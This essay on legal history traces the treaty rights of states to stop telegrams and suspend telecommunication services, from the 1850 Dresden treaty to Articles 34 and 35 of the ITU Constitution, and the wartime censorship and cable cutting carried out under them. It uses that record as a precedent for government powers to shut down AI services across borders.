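# State rights to halt cross-border telecommunications as a precedent for AI shutdown powers

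## Why telegraph treaties bear on the power to shut down AI

Since 1850, governments that connect their telegraph and telecommunication networks have kept a treaty right to halt the traffic. A state may block a particular private message because of its content or apparent danger (stoppage). It may also close an international service, entirely or only for certain routes or kinds of traffic, regardless of what individual messages contain (suspension). Both rights are now in the Constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency with 194 member states.

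Some governments now want, or already claim, a similar power over artificial intelligence. In June 2026 two of the most capable American AI models went offline worldwide for 18 days on the orders of the US government (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). An AI service, like a telegram, can depend on people and equipment in several countries, so one state's order can take effect in others. States have dealt with that problem in telecommunications for more than 170 years.

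### How a telegram crossed a border

Telegraph lines began to link the major towns of Europe in the 1840s, but each country had its own system, and a message could not pass directly from one network to the next. *1865 Paris*, ITU's history of its own founding, describes how clerks wrote the message out, translated it into the language of the next country and handed it to the border post on the other side, which sent it on over its own lines.

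In 1852, France and the Grand Duchy of Baden set up a joint telegraph station at Strasbourg with two employees, one from each side. According to ITU's *Pre-1865 International Telegraph Agreements*, when a telegram arrived from Paris, the French employee copied the text onto a special form and passed it across the table to his colleague, who translated it into German and telegraphed it onward. A message going farther could be handed over in a similar way at the next border.

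A clerk could read the whole message at each handover, so a government could stop it by instructing its own staff, without special equipment. Early rules also kept private messages readable. The *State Treaty between Austria, Prussia, Bavaria and Saxony of 25 July 1850*, signed in Dresden, required private senders to write in German and without code, while governments could use codes or foreign languages.

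States needed treaties because handing messages over at a border raised questions that neither side could settle alone, such as whose messages went first. Prussia and Austria dealt with this in October 1849, in what the ITU regards as the first truly international telegraph treaty. At their shared station in Oderberg, on the line between Berlin and Vienna, government messages went first, then railway messages, then the public's. Austrian telegrams took precedence on even dates and Prussian telegrams on odd dates.

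Under the Dresden treaty, the governments whose lines carried a telegram split the charge in proportion to distance. If a station in another member state rejected a private message, the sender got back only the charge for the distance the message had not yet covered.

By the late 1850s the telegraph agreements themselves had become an obstacle. The German-speaking states and their partners had one union, a group of western European states had another, and conferences between members of the two had produced further conventions. A single telegram could come under the Stuttgart, Brussels and Berne conventions in turn, depending on its route, and the three were similar but not fully consistent.

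### From the Telegraph Union to the ITU

In 1865 the French government invited the states of Europe to Paris to replace this patchwork with one treaty. It did not invite Britain, because private companies ran the telegraphs there. The organisers expected those companies to follow whatever the states agreed, as the minutes in *International Telegraph Conference Paris, 1865* (1965) show. The French foreign minister, Édouard Drouyn de Lhuys, told the delegates that they had met as "a veritable Peace Congress", because misunderstanding often caused wars and the telegraph would help nations exchange ideas. On 17 May 1865 twenty states signed the International Telegraph Convention, which created the International Telegraph Union.

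The convention's signatories recognised the right of all persons to correspond by international telegraph, in Article 4 of the French text that ITU reproduces in *Convention télégraphique internationale de Paris (1865) et Règlement de service international (1865)*. In the same document, each kept the power to stop private messages and to suspend the service, subject to a duty to give notice. Four governments had made a similar bargain in Dresden in 1850, before the union existed, when they opened their telegraphs to everyone but left each other free to take lines out of use.

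Governments were eager for telegraph traffic but kept a right to halt it, and that right may have helped make a common network acceptable to them. Joining the network let foreign offices send messages into a government's own territory, and a government that could close its section of the line at any time probably risked less by connecting it. The preamble of the 1865 convention is some evidence for this reading, since it records that the signatories wanted a permanent understanding while keeping their freedom of action over measures that did not concern the service as a whole. Even if the right to halt traffic helped governments to join, it did not necessarily protect the people who used the lines.

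In 1906, states founded a radiotelegraph union separate from the telegraph union. A joint conference in 1932 brought telegraphy, telephony and radio under one convention and adopted the name International Telecommunication Union (ITU). An agreement in force since 1949 made the ITU a specialized agency of the United Nations.

ITU allocates radio spectrum and satellite orbits and develops technical standards. Its members include states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. Under these clauses, the power to halt telecommunications belongs to the member states, not to ITU. When a state suspends service, the Secretary-General only passes its notice on to the other member states.

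The same bargain survives in the ITU Constitution. Member states recognise the public's right to correspond, reserve their own rights to stop and suspend telecommunications, and accept no responsibility toward users, particularly for claims for damages. The treaty therefore provides no compensation for people whose communications are halted, although it recognises their right to correspond.

At a conference that ended in Doha on 27 November 2026, governments made AI standards for security and interoperability one of the ITU's priorities for the next four years, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. They had arrived divided over how large a role the agency should have in governing the internet, and the ITU did not explain in its closing announcement how they had resolved the competing proposals. The ITU's work on AI standards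 therefore does not show that its members have agreed to bring AI under the old halting clauses.

### How an AI service crosses borders

The model behind a chatbot is, in physical terms, a very large file of numbers that a company loads onto specialised computers. Suppose that a developer in the United States builds such a model and runs it in a data centre in Ireland. A cloud provider in Japan runs a second copy under licence, and a hospital in Brazil pays for access. (The countries are only an illustration.)

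When a doctor in Brazil types a question, the text travels over the internet to a data centre in Ireland, perhaps through cables and exchanges in other countries. Computers in the Irish data centre run the model on the text and send back an answer, usually within seconds. No clerk copies out or translates the question at the border. If the data centre is full or out of order, software may route the question to a copy of the model in Japan, and the doctor may never notice.

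Each of the four governments has a hold on a different part of this arrangement:

- Brazil can order its network operators to block the service. The hospital loses access, and the model keeps running for everyone else.
- Ireland can order the data centre to switch off the computers on its territory, which does nothing to the copy in Japan.
- Japan is in the same position in reverse.
- The United States can order the developer to withdraw the model. This probably reaches furthest, but only as far as the developer controls the copies. If someone else holds the file and is willing to run it, the order may miss that copy altogether.

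A state's order has extraterritorial effect when it affects people or machines in another state. Here, the American order would cut off a Brazilian hospital that had no part in the decision.

The chain gets longer when the AI system is an agent, which carries out tasks with tools such as browsers and file systems rather than only answering questions. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, examines how law can interrupt agents whose activity runs across models, tools, cloud services, the businesses that deploy the agents, and their users. He argues that control is divided among many actors and that stopping the activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

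Stopping a telegram differed from shutting down an AI model in at least two ways. Stopping a telegram blocked one message, whereas withdrawing a model can interrupt the work of everyone who relies on it, for good purposes or bad. A telegram also needed an office to pass it on, while a copy of a model can keep working after its developer has lost control of it.

Private ownership only partly distinguishes AI from the telegraph. Companies also ran telegraph lines and submarine cables in the nineteenth century, and the states that signed the 1865 telegraph treaty promised to impose its rules, as far as possible, on companies they granted concessions. A state that wants to halt an AI service would likewise often have to act through a company, although it may never have granted that company a concession.

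### Shutdown powers and kill switches

An AI shutdown power is legal authority to order that an AI model or system stop running, or that access to it end. A kill switch, as the term is popularly used, is a technical means of stopping a system. People tend to confuse the two in public debate. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill US congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, is named after the technical means but also includes the legal power. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models, the most capable ones, after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

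The legal authority to shut down an AI model can exist without the technical ability to do it, and vice versa. A company may be able to turn off its model in minutes even though no public body has the authority to demand it, while a government may have that legal authority but no way to reach the copies.

A working switch also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Perez gives the example of a Massachusetts transit station where, in February 2026, a man fell on an escalator and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. The stop button was marked and anyone could have pressed it, but nobody did until a transit employee arrived. The man died ten days later. Perez points out that the opposite error is also dangerous, because stopping an escalator without cause can injure riders. People could make the same two errors with AI, by leaving a dangerous system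 running or by needlessly cutting off a service that others depend on.

The telegraph treaties were largely about authority. Any clerk could physically leave a message unsent, but governments had to agree on when he was entitled to do so and whom they then had to tell. The telecommunication record is therefore most useful for deciding when an AI system may be shut down and who must be told, and much less useful for building a switch that works against a system capable of evading it.

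### Precedent in three senses

People who call the telecommunication treaties a precedent for AI shutdowns may have quite different claims in mind.

Those who cite the telegraph treaties may mean that the treaties already apply to AI as law. A state that blocks its residents' connection to a foreign chatbot is cutting off a telecommunication, so the ITU's rules plausibly cover that act today. It is much less clear that they cover an order to switch off computers inside a data centre, because that order targets a machine rather than a message. Whether the claim holds depends on the wording of the treaties and how states have understood it.

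They may instead mean that the treaties are a model to copy. Legislators could borrow the design whether or not the old clauses bind anyone in an AI case. Under that design, states promise to keep a service open, explicitly reserve a power to halt it, and accept a duty to notify one another. Whether legislators should borrow it depends on how well it has worked, and on whether AI resembles telecommunications in the respects that made it work.

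People who cite telegraph treaties as a precedent may also mean them as a warning. A government can use a power reserved for real dangers to silence opponents or hide its own conduct. This warning applies to AI only if the abuses came from features that an AI shutdown power would share, such as vague grounds or the lack of an independent judge. Neither a clause's legal force over AI nor the number of states it binds determines whether it is worth copying.

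### Five questions for any halting power

Telegraph offices and data centres have little in common technically, so a useful comparison has to look at the rules for halting them. For any stop mechanism, Perez asks what can technically be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies the interruption and whose knowledge counts. The five questions below overlap with his but treat notice, review and restoration separately. Restoration here means the decision and procedure that allow a halted service to resume.

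1. What triggers the power? The trigger may be a specific danger, a breach of law or simply a government's judgment that a halt is necessary. The looser it is, the harder it becomes to show that anyone has misused the power.
2. Who decides? It could be a minister, a court, a regulator or a company. Under the Dresden treaty the supervisor of the telegraph station, or his deputy, decided whether to refuse a private message.
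3. Who must be told? Senders and users need to know that a halt is deliberate if they are to challenge it or find another route. Other states need to know when it affects their own people.
4. Who reviews the decision? A right to complain is worth little if the reviewer answers to the official who gave the order, or cannot reverse it.
5. How does service resume? There may be a time limit, a condition for the operator to meet, or neither. Without one, a halt that a government describes as temporary can go on indefinitely.

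## The two treaty rights: stopping a message and suspending a service

A user whose message never arrives may not know whether a government stopped that message or suspended the whole service, but the difference matters legally. A government has to judge a message to stop it, for example by finding that it endangers national security, but can suspend a service without judging any message. Where a treaty requires notice of a stoppage, the notice goes to the sender or to the office that accepted the message, while notice of a suspension goes to other governments.

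### Stopping a message: Dresden, Paris and St Petersburg

Article 19 of the Dresden treaty of 1850, as published in Austria's General Imperial Journal of Laws and Government, required telegraph offices to refuse any private message whose content broke the law or seemed unsuitable on grounds of public good or morality. The offices could not check state messages in this way. The governments were to choose the authorities that would hear complaints against a station's decisions.

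Article 19 did not require the office to tell the sender that it had stopped his message, although he would presumably have found out when he received a refund. Under Article 35, he recovered the whole charge if the station that rejected his message belonged to the same government as the station that had accepted it. If the rejecting station was in another member state, he recovered only part of the charge.

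The Paris convention of 1865 replaced the duty with a right. In the French text that the ITU reproduces, Article 19 let each state stop any private telegram that appeared dangerous to its security, or that was contrary to its laws, public order or decency. State security was a new ground. The state had to warn the sender immediately. Telegraph offices at either end of the route or along it could exercise this control, but their decisions could be referred to the central administration, whose ruling was final.

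The 1865 rules gave the sender more protection than the next convention or today's ITU Constitution. Under those rules, he learned that his message had been stopped, and a higher authority could reverse the decision. But that authority was the telegraph administration's own head office, so the review was hardly independent. The wording also leaves unclear whether the sender could request a review or only the telegraph office could refer doubtful cases to the head office.

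Ten years later, in St Petersburg, the states rewrote the convention. Article 7 of the 1875 text kept the grounds for stopping a telegram but dropped both the promise to warn the sender and the recourse to the central administration. Separate service regulations now covered procedure, and telegraph administrations revised them at Budapest in 1896 and London in 1903 while the convention stayed in place. *The International Telegraph Convention of St. Petersburg* (Twisaday and Neilson, 1903) prints the London version in French and English, including its section on stopping telegrams. Any duty to give notice of a stoppage therefore depended on rules that the administrations could change without a new treaty.

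### Example: Berlin stops a telegram from Paris

Suppose a grain merchant in Paris telegraphs a partner in St Petersburg in 1866, the year the Paris convention took effect. France, Prussia and Russia have all signed the convention. The French office collects the charge and sends the message through Berlin, where a clerk reads it and thinks it is dangerous to the Prussian state.

The Berlin office can stop the telegram on its own authority, because Article 19 covers intermediate offices as well as those at either end. Appeals go to the central administration, presumably Prussia's, whose ruling is final. France and Russia have no say, even though the telegram was sent from one to the other.

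Prussia must warn the merchant immediately, but Article 19 does not require it to give him a reason. It also does not have to tell the Russian government or the partner in St Petersburg, who may go on waiting for news.

Under Article 46, the state that collected the charge refunds the sender if the transmission did not take place, and may then recover money from the other states. France would therefore repay the merchant. The article does not mention stoppage, and France could perhaps argue that it had transmitted the message over its own part of the route, but the natural reading is that the merchant gets the full charge back. This is better for him than the Dresden rule. He has three months to claim. He cannot recover the value of a sale lost because the message never arrived, since Article 6 of the convention excludes any responsibility for the service.

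The merchant might have tried writing in code. Article 9 allowed private messages in code between two states that both accepted them. This condition did not apply to messages in transit, so if France and Russia both accepted code, Prussia probably could not refuse the telegram merely because it banned code at home. The clerk in Berlin would then have had to decide whether to stop a message he could not read.

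Article 25 also required senders to register coded telegrams. The destination office telegraphed a full copy of each registered message back to the sender, so a merchant who received no copy had good reason to suspect a problem, even without a warning from Berlin.

### Article 34 today

If Berlin stopped the same telegram under Article 34 of the current ITU Constitution, the merchant would be worse off. Germany would not have to notify the merchant, only the office of origin in Paris, and not even that office if notice appeared dangerous to German security. The Constitution provides no recourse to a central administration and has no clause on refunds.

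The security exception exists because a notice might warn a suspect that the police have read his messages. But the state that stops the message also decides whether notice would be dangerous, and it doesn't have to tell anyone that it has used the exception. Outsiders therefore can't know whether a state that gave no notice had a valid security reason or simply neglected its duty.

The second paragraph of Article 34 lets states cut off "any other private telecommunications" on the same grounds, without requiring them to notify anyone. Few people now send telegrams, so this paragraph covers most of what they do send. The 1932 Madrid convention had a similar paragraph, but it covered only private telephone calls. The lack of notice made some sense for calls, because a caller whose line goes dead knows it at once, even if he doesn't know why, whereas someone whose e-mail disappears on the way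 may never find out.

An e-mail may not even fall under the second paragraph. The Constitution defines a telegram as "written matter intended to be transmitted by telegraphy for delivery to the addressee", and telegraphy as telecommunication that the recipient can record as a document or store for later use. An e-mail fits these definitions surprisingly well, and if it counted as a telegram, states would have to notify the office of origin when they stopped one. A government could reply that e-mail plainly belongs among the "other" telecommunications. That is probably the more natural reading, but it would limit the notice duty to telegrams, a service that has almost disappeared.

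A smaller change in the wording also favours the state. In 1865, a state could stop a telegram that appeared dangerous to its security or one that was in fact contrary to the law. In today's English text, "may appear" covers both grounds, so an official no longer needs to establish that a message is illegal.

States added one protection at their 1998 conference in Minneapolis. Both paragraphs now allow states to act only "in accordance with their national law", a phrase missing from the 1992 text in ITU's *Final Acts of the Additional Plenipotentiary Conference* (1993). The amendment took effect on 1 January 2000. A minister who cuts off communications without any basis in domestic law now arguably breaks the treaty as well.

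How much Article 34's domestic-law requirement protects users depends on the law in question. The article sets no standard for that law, so a statute that let a minister cut off anything he liked would seem to meet the requirement. Human-rights law sets stricter requirements for such a statute, but Article 34 does not mention human rights.

### Suspending a service

The right to suspend has lost most of its stated limits since 1850.

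| Treaty | What a government may suspend | Limits in the text | Whom it must notify immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden 1850, Article 4 | Individual lines, for all or certain types of correspondence | Only temporarily, at the government's discretion | The other governments in the union |
| Paris 1865, Article 20 | The international service, entirely or on certain lines and for certain kinds of correspondence | For an indefinite time, if the government judges it necessary | Every other contracting government |
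| St Petersburg 1875, Article 8 | As in 1865 | As in 1865 | As in 1865 |
| ITU Constitution, Article 35 | The international service, entirely or for certain relations and kinds of correspondence, whether outgoing, incoming or in transit | None | Every other member state, through the Secretary-General |

"Relations" here means traffic between particular countries, so a state can close its service with one neighbour and keep it open with another.

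In 1850 a suspension had to be temporary. In 1865 it could last indefinitely, but the government had to judge it necessary. Today's Article 35 does not contain that condition either. Removing this condition may matter little in practice, because a government that is the sole judge of necessity can always find a suspension necessary. But other states have less to question when a government does not have to claim that a suspension is necessary.

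The states also did not add "in accordance with their national law" to Article 35 when they revised it at the same conference in 1998. The ITU Constitution therefore requires a government to have a basis in domestic law to stop one private message, but not to suspend its entire international service. The government's own constitution or human-rights obligations may well require a legal basis for a suspension.

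One possible explanation is that the clause was mainly about running a network. An administration whose neighbour closes a line needs to know at once so that it can reroute traffic, but it does not need to know the reason. The 1865 convention supports this reading, since Article 57 also required states to telegraph one another about interruptions on their lines. None of the four treaties requires a government to tell the public about a suspension, so governments that later used Article 8 in wartime had to notify one another but not the people they had cut off.

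### Do governments give notice?

The International Telecommunication Regulations, which supplement the Constitution and bind ITU members, make the duty to notify slightly more specific. Under Article 7 of the 1988 Regulations, a state that suspends international services "partially or totally" must immediately notify the Secretary-General of the suspension and of the later return to normal conditions. The Secretary-General must pass both notices on to the other members at once.

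A conference in Dubai revised the Regulations in 2012 and kept this rule, but many states refused to sign the new version because of disagreements over the internet. A revision binds only states that have consented to it, so members do not all follow the same text, but the differences have little effect on this rule.

The duty to report that service has resumed is the closest this part of ITU law comes to a rule on restoration. A government has no deadline for resuming service and does not have to review the suspension in the meantime. Neither the Constitution nor the Regulations require its notice of suspension to include the reasons, the area affected or the expected duration.

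It is unclear how often governments notify the ITU when they shut down the internet. Nobody has to publish these notices, so 193 governments could receive one without the affected users hearing of it. The lack of a public notice is therefore weak evidence that a government failed to give notice.

Governments can also argue that they owed no notice. If a government blocks a website, it might say that it is cutting off unlawful communications under the second paragraph of Article 34. If it shuts down mobile data in one province, it might say that the measure is domestic and that Article 35 covers only the international service. That second argument is weaker when the order also stops people in the province from reaching foreign services.

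A state that ignores the duty faces few formal consequences. Under Article 39, members undertake to inform one another of infringements and, since 1998, to assist one another "as appropriate". Suspending a service in secret carries no penalty comparable to the one in Article 28, under which a state that falls two years behind on its contributions loses its vote in the union.

### What the surrounding clauses add

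Several other articles of the Constitution bear on how far the two rights reach.

Article 33 recognises the public's right to correspond and requires services, charges and safeguards to be the same for all users in each category of correspondence. This requirement could matter when a government slows or blocks traffic for only one group of users. But Article 33 can hardly forbid every halt, because in the next two articles member states reserve the power to halt traffic.

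Article 38 requires states to take the steps necessary to establish the channels and installations for the "rapid and uninterrupted exchange" of international telecommunications. They must also safeguard the channels and installations within their jurisdiction and maintain the sections of international circuits they control. Someone challenging an internet shutdown might rely on this article, but it mostly covers building and maintaining equipment, and a government can switch off a service without damaging any cable.

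Articles 34 and 35 are also more specific than Article 38, so a state that meets their conditions probably does not breach Article 38. A state that suspends its service without notifying anyone has broken the condition attached to Article 35, and other members can argue that it can no longer rely on that article to excuse the interruption. The Constitution does not settle whether failing to notify makes the suspension itself unlawful or is only a separate breach.

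Member states disclaim responsibility toward users in Article 36, which covers both technical failures and deliberate halts. The article does not stop a state from compensating people under its own law.

Article 40 gives absolute priority to telecommunications concerning safety of life and to exceptionally urgent epidemiological messages from the World Health Organization, with government traffic after them. In 1865, state telegrams went first, then the telegraph service's own messages, then everyone else's.

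A government might argue, however, that a complete suspension leaves nothing to prioritise, since priority normally decides which traffic goes first on a working network. Article 35 also contains no exception for emergencies. But the duty in Article 40 is absolute and has no exception for suspensions. A state can avoid the problem by keeping emergency communications running when it suspends everything else, and would find it hard to explain not doing so.

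Article 56 covers disputes about these provisions. States may negotiate, use diplomatic channels or agree on another method. If they adopt none of these, any state in the dispute may turn to arbitration. An optional protocol makes settlement compulsory between states that have joined it. Only states can use these procedures, so a company whose service a government blocks, or a patient who cannot reach a doctor abroad, has to persuade a government to take up the case.

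### From telegrams to the internet

The drafters of these clauses had telegraph lines in mind, but the Constitution's definition of telecommunication easily covers internet traffic. It includes any transmission of signs, signals, writing, images, sounds or "intelligence of any nature" by wire, radio, optical or other electromagnetic systems.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) takes the same view. A group of international lawyers wrote it at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, to set out how existing international law applies to cyber operations. Under Rule 62, a state may suspend international cyber communication services within its territory, in part or in full, and must immediately notify other states. The state may also stop a private cyber communication that appears contrary to its national security, laws, public order or decency.

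Rule 62 closely follows the ITU Constitution, including in requiring notice for suspensions but not for stoppages. It also limits suspension to services within the state's own territory. Article 35 does not state this limit, although a state could hardly suspend a service it does not control. The manual does not bind states, but it is useful evidence of how specialists read the old clauses. Where it differs from the Constitution, the Constitution prevails for ITU members.

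A stronger doubt is whether the old categories suit what governments now do to internet traffic. Three cases show where they fit badly.

When a government orders internet providers to block a foreign messaging app, the order looks more like a suspension of certain kinds of correspondence than a cut-off under Article 34. Article 34 concerns communications that may appear dangerous or unlawful, but the order blocks every message on the app regardless of content. The government may still prefer to call it a cut-off, because a suspension requires notice to every other member state and a cut-off requires none. Its best argument is that the app itself is illegal, for example because it has no licence, so everything sent through it is contrary to the law. If that argument worked, a government could avoid the notice duty by banning a service before blocking it.

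A government may instead slow the app until messages take minutes to send, which does not clearly stop, cut off or suspend anything. If so, neither reserved right applies, and neither can justify the slowdown against the promise of rapid exchange in Article 38. But it would be odd if states could lawfully close a service but not slow it down. Slowing a service until people can no longer use it should probably count as suspending it, with the same duty to notify. The Regulations support this reading because they cover partial suspensions as well as total ones. A mild slowdown is harder to classify, and users may not be able to tell it from ordinary congestion.

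The last case is a landlocked country whose only cable to the sea crosses a neighbour. Article 35 expressly covers traffic in transit, so the neighbour may cut the connection as long as it immediately notifies the other members. It does not have to consult the landlocked state first or give it time to find another route. The landlocked state could complain under Article 38 that its neighbour had failed to maintain its section of the circuit, but the difficulty again is that Article 35 is more specific. It could also seek arbitration, but its people might remain offline during the proceedings.

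Encryption makes it harder for a transit state to stop individual messages, and may therefore make suspending a service more tempting. The clerk in Berlin could pick out one telegram because he could usually read them all. A state that carries encrypted internet traffic often cannot tell a dangerous message from a harmless one. It may be able to identify and block a service or destination, but doing so halts far more than the message it objects to.

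### The 2026 conference

ITU members could revise these clauses at their conference in Doha in November 2026. Under Article 55, a proposal to amend the Constitution has to arrive at least eight months before the conference opens. ITU's *Documents*, the conference's guide to submissions, lists the deadline as 9 March 2026. After that date, members could only modify amendments already proposed. Adoption required approval from two-thirds of the accredited delegations with a right to vote.

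At least some members wanted to leave the text unchanged. The United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) asked for no change to the Constitution or its companion Convention because the current text was clear, complete and flexible enough, according to the proposal. Another proposal, published by the ITU, also asked for no change to the Convention and described it as stable and coherent.

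CircleID reported that 158 of the 179 member states that attended signed the conference's Final Acts. The ITU posted a provisional version on 27 November but restricted it to authorised users, so it is not yet publicly clear whether delegates debated Articles 34 and 35. CircleID's account mentions neither article, and its list of agreed priorities does not include internet shutdowns.

Members had also disagreed beforehand about whether to renegotiate the Regulations or end the review process altogether. New negotiations would at least give states a chance to decide what a notice of suspension must contain and whether the public may see it. They could also revive the dispute over the internet that split the 2012 conference, which is why the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, opposed them.

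## Wartime censorship, cable cutting and seizure

In wartime, governments halted telecommunications in three ways, each under different law. They suspended or censored traffic on lines they controlled, using the right they had reserved in the telegraph convention. They cut cables that served an enemy, which the convention did not address. They also took over private networks at home under domestic law. A merchant's chances of receiving an explanation or compensation for a lost connection depended on which power the government had used.

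### Coded telegrams to southern Africa, 1899

In October 1899, Britain went to war with two Boer republics, the Transvaal and the Orange Free State. Telegraph companies charged by the word, so merchants used code books in which one word stood for a whole phrase. A censor without the book could not tell an order for wool from a report on troop movements.

On 2 February 1900 Robert Hanbury, a Treasury minister, told the House of Commons that Britain had issued notices under Article 8 of the 1875 convention, the clause on suspending service (Hansard, 1900). The notices suspended telegrams in code or cipher to and from fourteen territories. All other telegrams to and from those territories had to pass a censor at Aden or Cape Town.

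Only two of the fourteen territories on the list were enemy states. The others included German East Africa, French Madagascar and Portuguese Mozambique, whose governments were not at war with anyone in the region. Article 8 did not require Britain to exempt neutrals.

British merchants came to feel worse off than foreigners. By March 1900 the army was allowing coded messages to Lourenço Marques, the port in Mozambique, but not to Britain's own colonies in South Africa. When an MP asked why, a War Office minister replied that the commander-in-chief had recommended the distinction on military grounds (Hansard, 26 March 1900). In August another MP proposed that merchants submit their code books for approval in advance. The government replied that it was considering whether to relax the rules, which had been in force in Cape Colony and Natal since November 1899, according to Hansard.

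Parliament could ask questions but got little information. According to Hansard, a minister told the Commons on 8 March 1900 that military officers ran the censorship under the field marshal's authority, and that it was "not desirable" to explain how they did it.

The army therefore largely decided what merchants could send. Other governments received notice, and merchants bore the expense of spelling out their messages in ordinary words. The ban on private codes continued after the Boer forces surrendered on 31 May 1902. Sixteen days later, a minister could not say when the censorship would be lifted, only that he hoped the date was not distant (Hansard, 1902).

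### The suspension of August 1914

Britain's next suspension covered its whole empire. Colonial authorities in Hong Kong published the notice on 3 August 1914, the day before Britain declared war on Germany (The Hongkong Government Gazette, *Notification of Suspension of Telegraph and Radio-Telegraph Services throughout the Empire*, 1914). Britain invoked Article 8 and a matching clause in the radiotelegraph convention to suspend all telegrams to, from or through the United Kingdom and every British possession and protectorate, except official telegrams of the British and colonial governments.

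In practice, Britain kept the service open. It banned codes and let censors read the rest, and private telegrams in plain language continued in large numbers. The blanket notice probably made this easier, because a government that had suspended everything could readmit messages on whatever conditions it liked. The notice also blurred the line between suspending a service and stopping a message, because once Britain had notified other governments, its censors could stop individual telegrams without telling the senders.

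Some governments acted without announcing it. On 1 August, neutral Denmark's telegraph directorate secretly ordered staff to intercept foreign-bound telegrams containing "sensational and false messages" about Danish conditions or the public mood, according to EHNE, an online encyclopaedia of European history. Denmark presumably relied on its right to stop particular messages, for which the 1875 convention itself required no notice.

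The United States, still neutral, became the main complainant. It had never joined the 1875 convention, so it could not invoke that treaty and had to rely on diplomacy. Western Union, an American telegraph company, wanted to be able to ask what had happened to undelivered messages. Page (1914), in *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State*, forwarded a reply from the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey. Grey would not permit enquiries about telegrams that censors had stopped "in the public interest", because such enquiries would make the censorship less useful.

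British traders faced restrictions too. On 27 August an MP asked the government to let responsible firms use approved codes, but the Postmaster-General refused, according to Hansard (1914).

A month later, in the State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Page)* (1914), Washington formally objected that Britain was suppressing harmless commercial cables between the United States and other neutral countries, and that it was not telling senders their messages had gone undelivered. In the second objection, Washington was asking for notice to senders, which the 1865 treaty had guaranteed and the 1875 treaty had dropped.

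Complaints kept growing. On 3 December, Bryan (1914) passed on a protest from cotton traders in Galveston, Texas, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Page)*. Spring Rice (1914) wrote in *The British Ambassador (Spring Rice) to the Secretary of State* that about 50,000 commercial telegrams a day passed through the censorship, and that censors had delayed or stopped a small number on suspicion that they concealed military or political news. In a concession that December, Britain agreed that the censor would tell the US ambassador in London whether he had stopped a telegram, and why, if the Americans supplied its date and the addresses of both parties.

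This was more than the 1875 convention required, since a sender could now learn why his message had been stopped. But he first had to suspect that it was missing and then get his own government to ask. The arrangement also gave him no way to have the decision reversed.

Britain refused further concessions in March 1915, when Western Union was seeking an arrangement on codes. US Ambassador Page forwarded Foreign Secretary Grey's reply that Britain still needed "complete control over trade telegrams" to and from neutral countries bordering Germany. Grey added that the views of a private cable company were irrelevant.

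The American position changed when the United States entered the war. On the night of 25–26 July 1917 the US Navy began censoring every cablegram that crossed the Atlantic to, from or through the country. Three weeks later, Lansing (1917), in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Page)*, advised against relaxing the British censorship that his department had once protested. By then merchants had lived for three years with restrictions that Britain had imposed on its own authority. Britain had notified governments, but the convention excluded any liability to the people whose messages Britain stopped.

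### Cutting cables in 1898

A government can suspend service only on lines that it or its companies control. A navy could stop traffic on an enemy's cable by lifting it from the seabed and cutting it.

The *International Convention for the Protection of Submarine Telegraphic Cables* (1884), in force from 1888, protected cables in peacetime. It required states to punish anyone who broke a cable outside territorial waters deliberately or through culpable negligence. A shipowner who could prove that he had sacrificed an anchor or a net to avoid damaging a cable could recover the loss from the cable's owner.

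The treaty's rules did not bind countries at war, so they did not cover a cable cut by one of their warships. Article XV left the "freedom of action of belligerents" unrestricted, and Britain declared when it signed that a belligerent could treat submarine cables "as if the Convention did not exist".

The United States used this freedom in its war with Spain. In 1898 a British firm, the Eastern Extension company, operated a cable from Manila in the Spanish Philippines to Hong Kong under Spanish concessions. The American commodore George Dewey entered Manila Bay on 1 May and destroyed or captured the Spanish warships there. The same day he proposed, through the British consul, that both sides use the cable. The Spanish captain-general refused, and on 2 May Dewey cut the cable inside the bay. On 23 May the Americans cut a second cable, from Manila to Capiz, also in the Philippines.

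Spain then formally ordered the company to seal the other end of the cable, at Hong Kong, so that the Americans could not use it, and the company did so on 10 May. When the US Navy Department proposed to restore the connection, the company replied that Spain had forbidden it to carry messages from the Philippines. The British government later asked Spain to let the cable reopen for the sake of shipping, but Spain would agree only on terms that the United States could not accept.

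Spain had no authority over Hong Kong, which was British territory, but the company did not want to violate its concession from Spain. The American developer in the earlier example, which withdraws a model from data centres abroad on its own government's orders, would be in a similar position.

#### Who pays for a cut cable?

The company spent a little over £912 on repairing the two cables, and Britain claimed the money from the United States on its behalf. An arbitral tribunal decided the claim on 9 November 1923 in *Eastern Extension, Australasia and China Telegraph Company, Ltd. v. United States*. By then both governments agreed that cutting the cables had been a proper military measure, and they disagreed only about payment.

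Britain conceded that no treaty or specific rule in 1898 required compensation, and argued from fairness instead. The tribunal turned to general principles, under which a belligerent may deprive its enemy of communication by sea, and saw no reason to treat telegraph cables differently from ships. It also rejected a comparison with requisition, because a state gains the right to use requisitioned neutral property only by paying for it, whereas its right to cut an enemy's communications does not depend on payment.

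The company's relationship with Spain counted heavily against it. Spain supervised the cable service, housed the stations in state offices and had reserved the right to suspend dangerous messages. The company had accepted the risks in exchange for privileges including a partial monopoly and tax exemptions. The tribunal took the company's obedience to the order at Hong Kong as confirmation that it was operating as a Spanish public service and could not claim to be a neutral business.

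Britain also pointed out that the United States had compensated a French company for cables cut in the same war. The tribunal answered that a government may treat foreigners of different nationalities differently unless it has agreed otherwise. It added that the French company had quickly repaired its cables at American request, and that the US Navy had used them to communicate with President McKinley. In a parallel claim, the *Case of the Cuba Submarine Telegraph Company, Limited*, the tribunal applied practically the same principles and found the military character of the company's service even clearer.

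A naval commander thus made the decision to cut the Manila cables. Spain had at most an implied warning, in the offer it had refused. The company had to make repairs before service resumed, and it never recovered the cost. Its loss was small, but the same reasoning would have applied to a much larger one.

### Article 54 and the German cables

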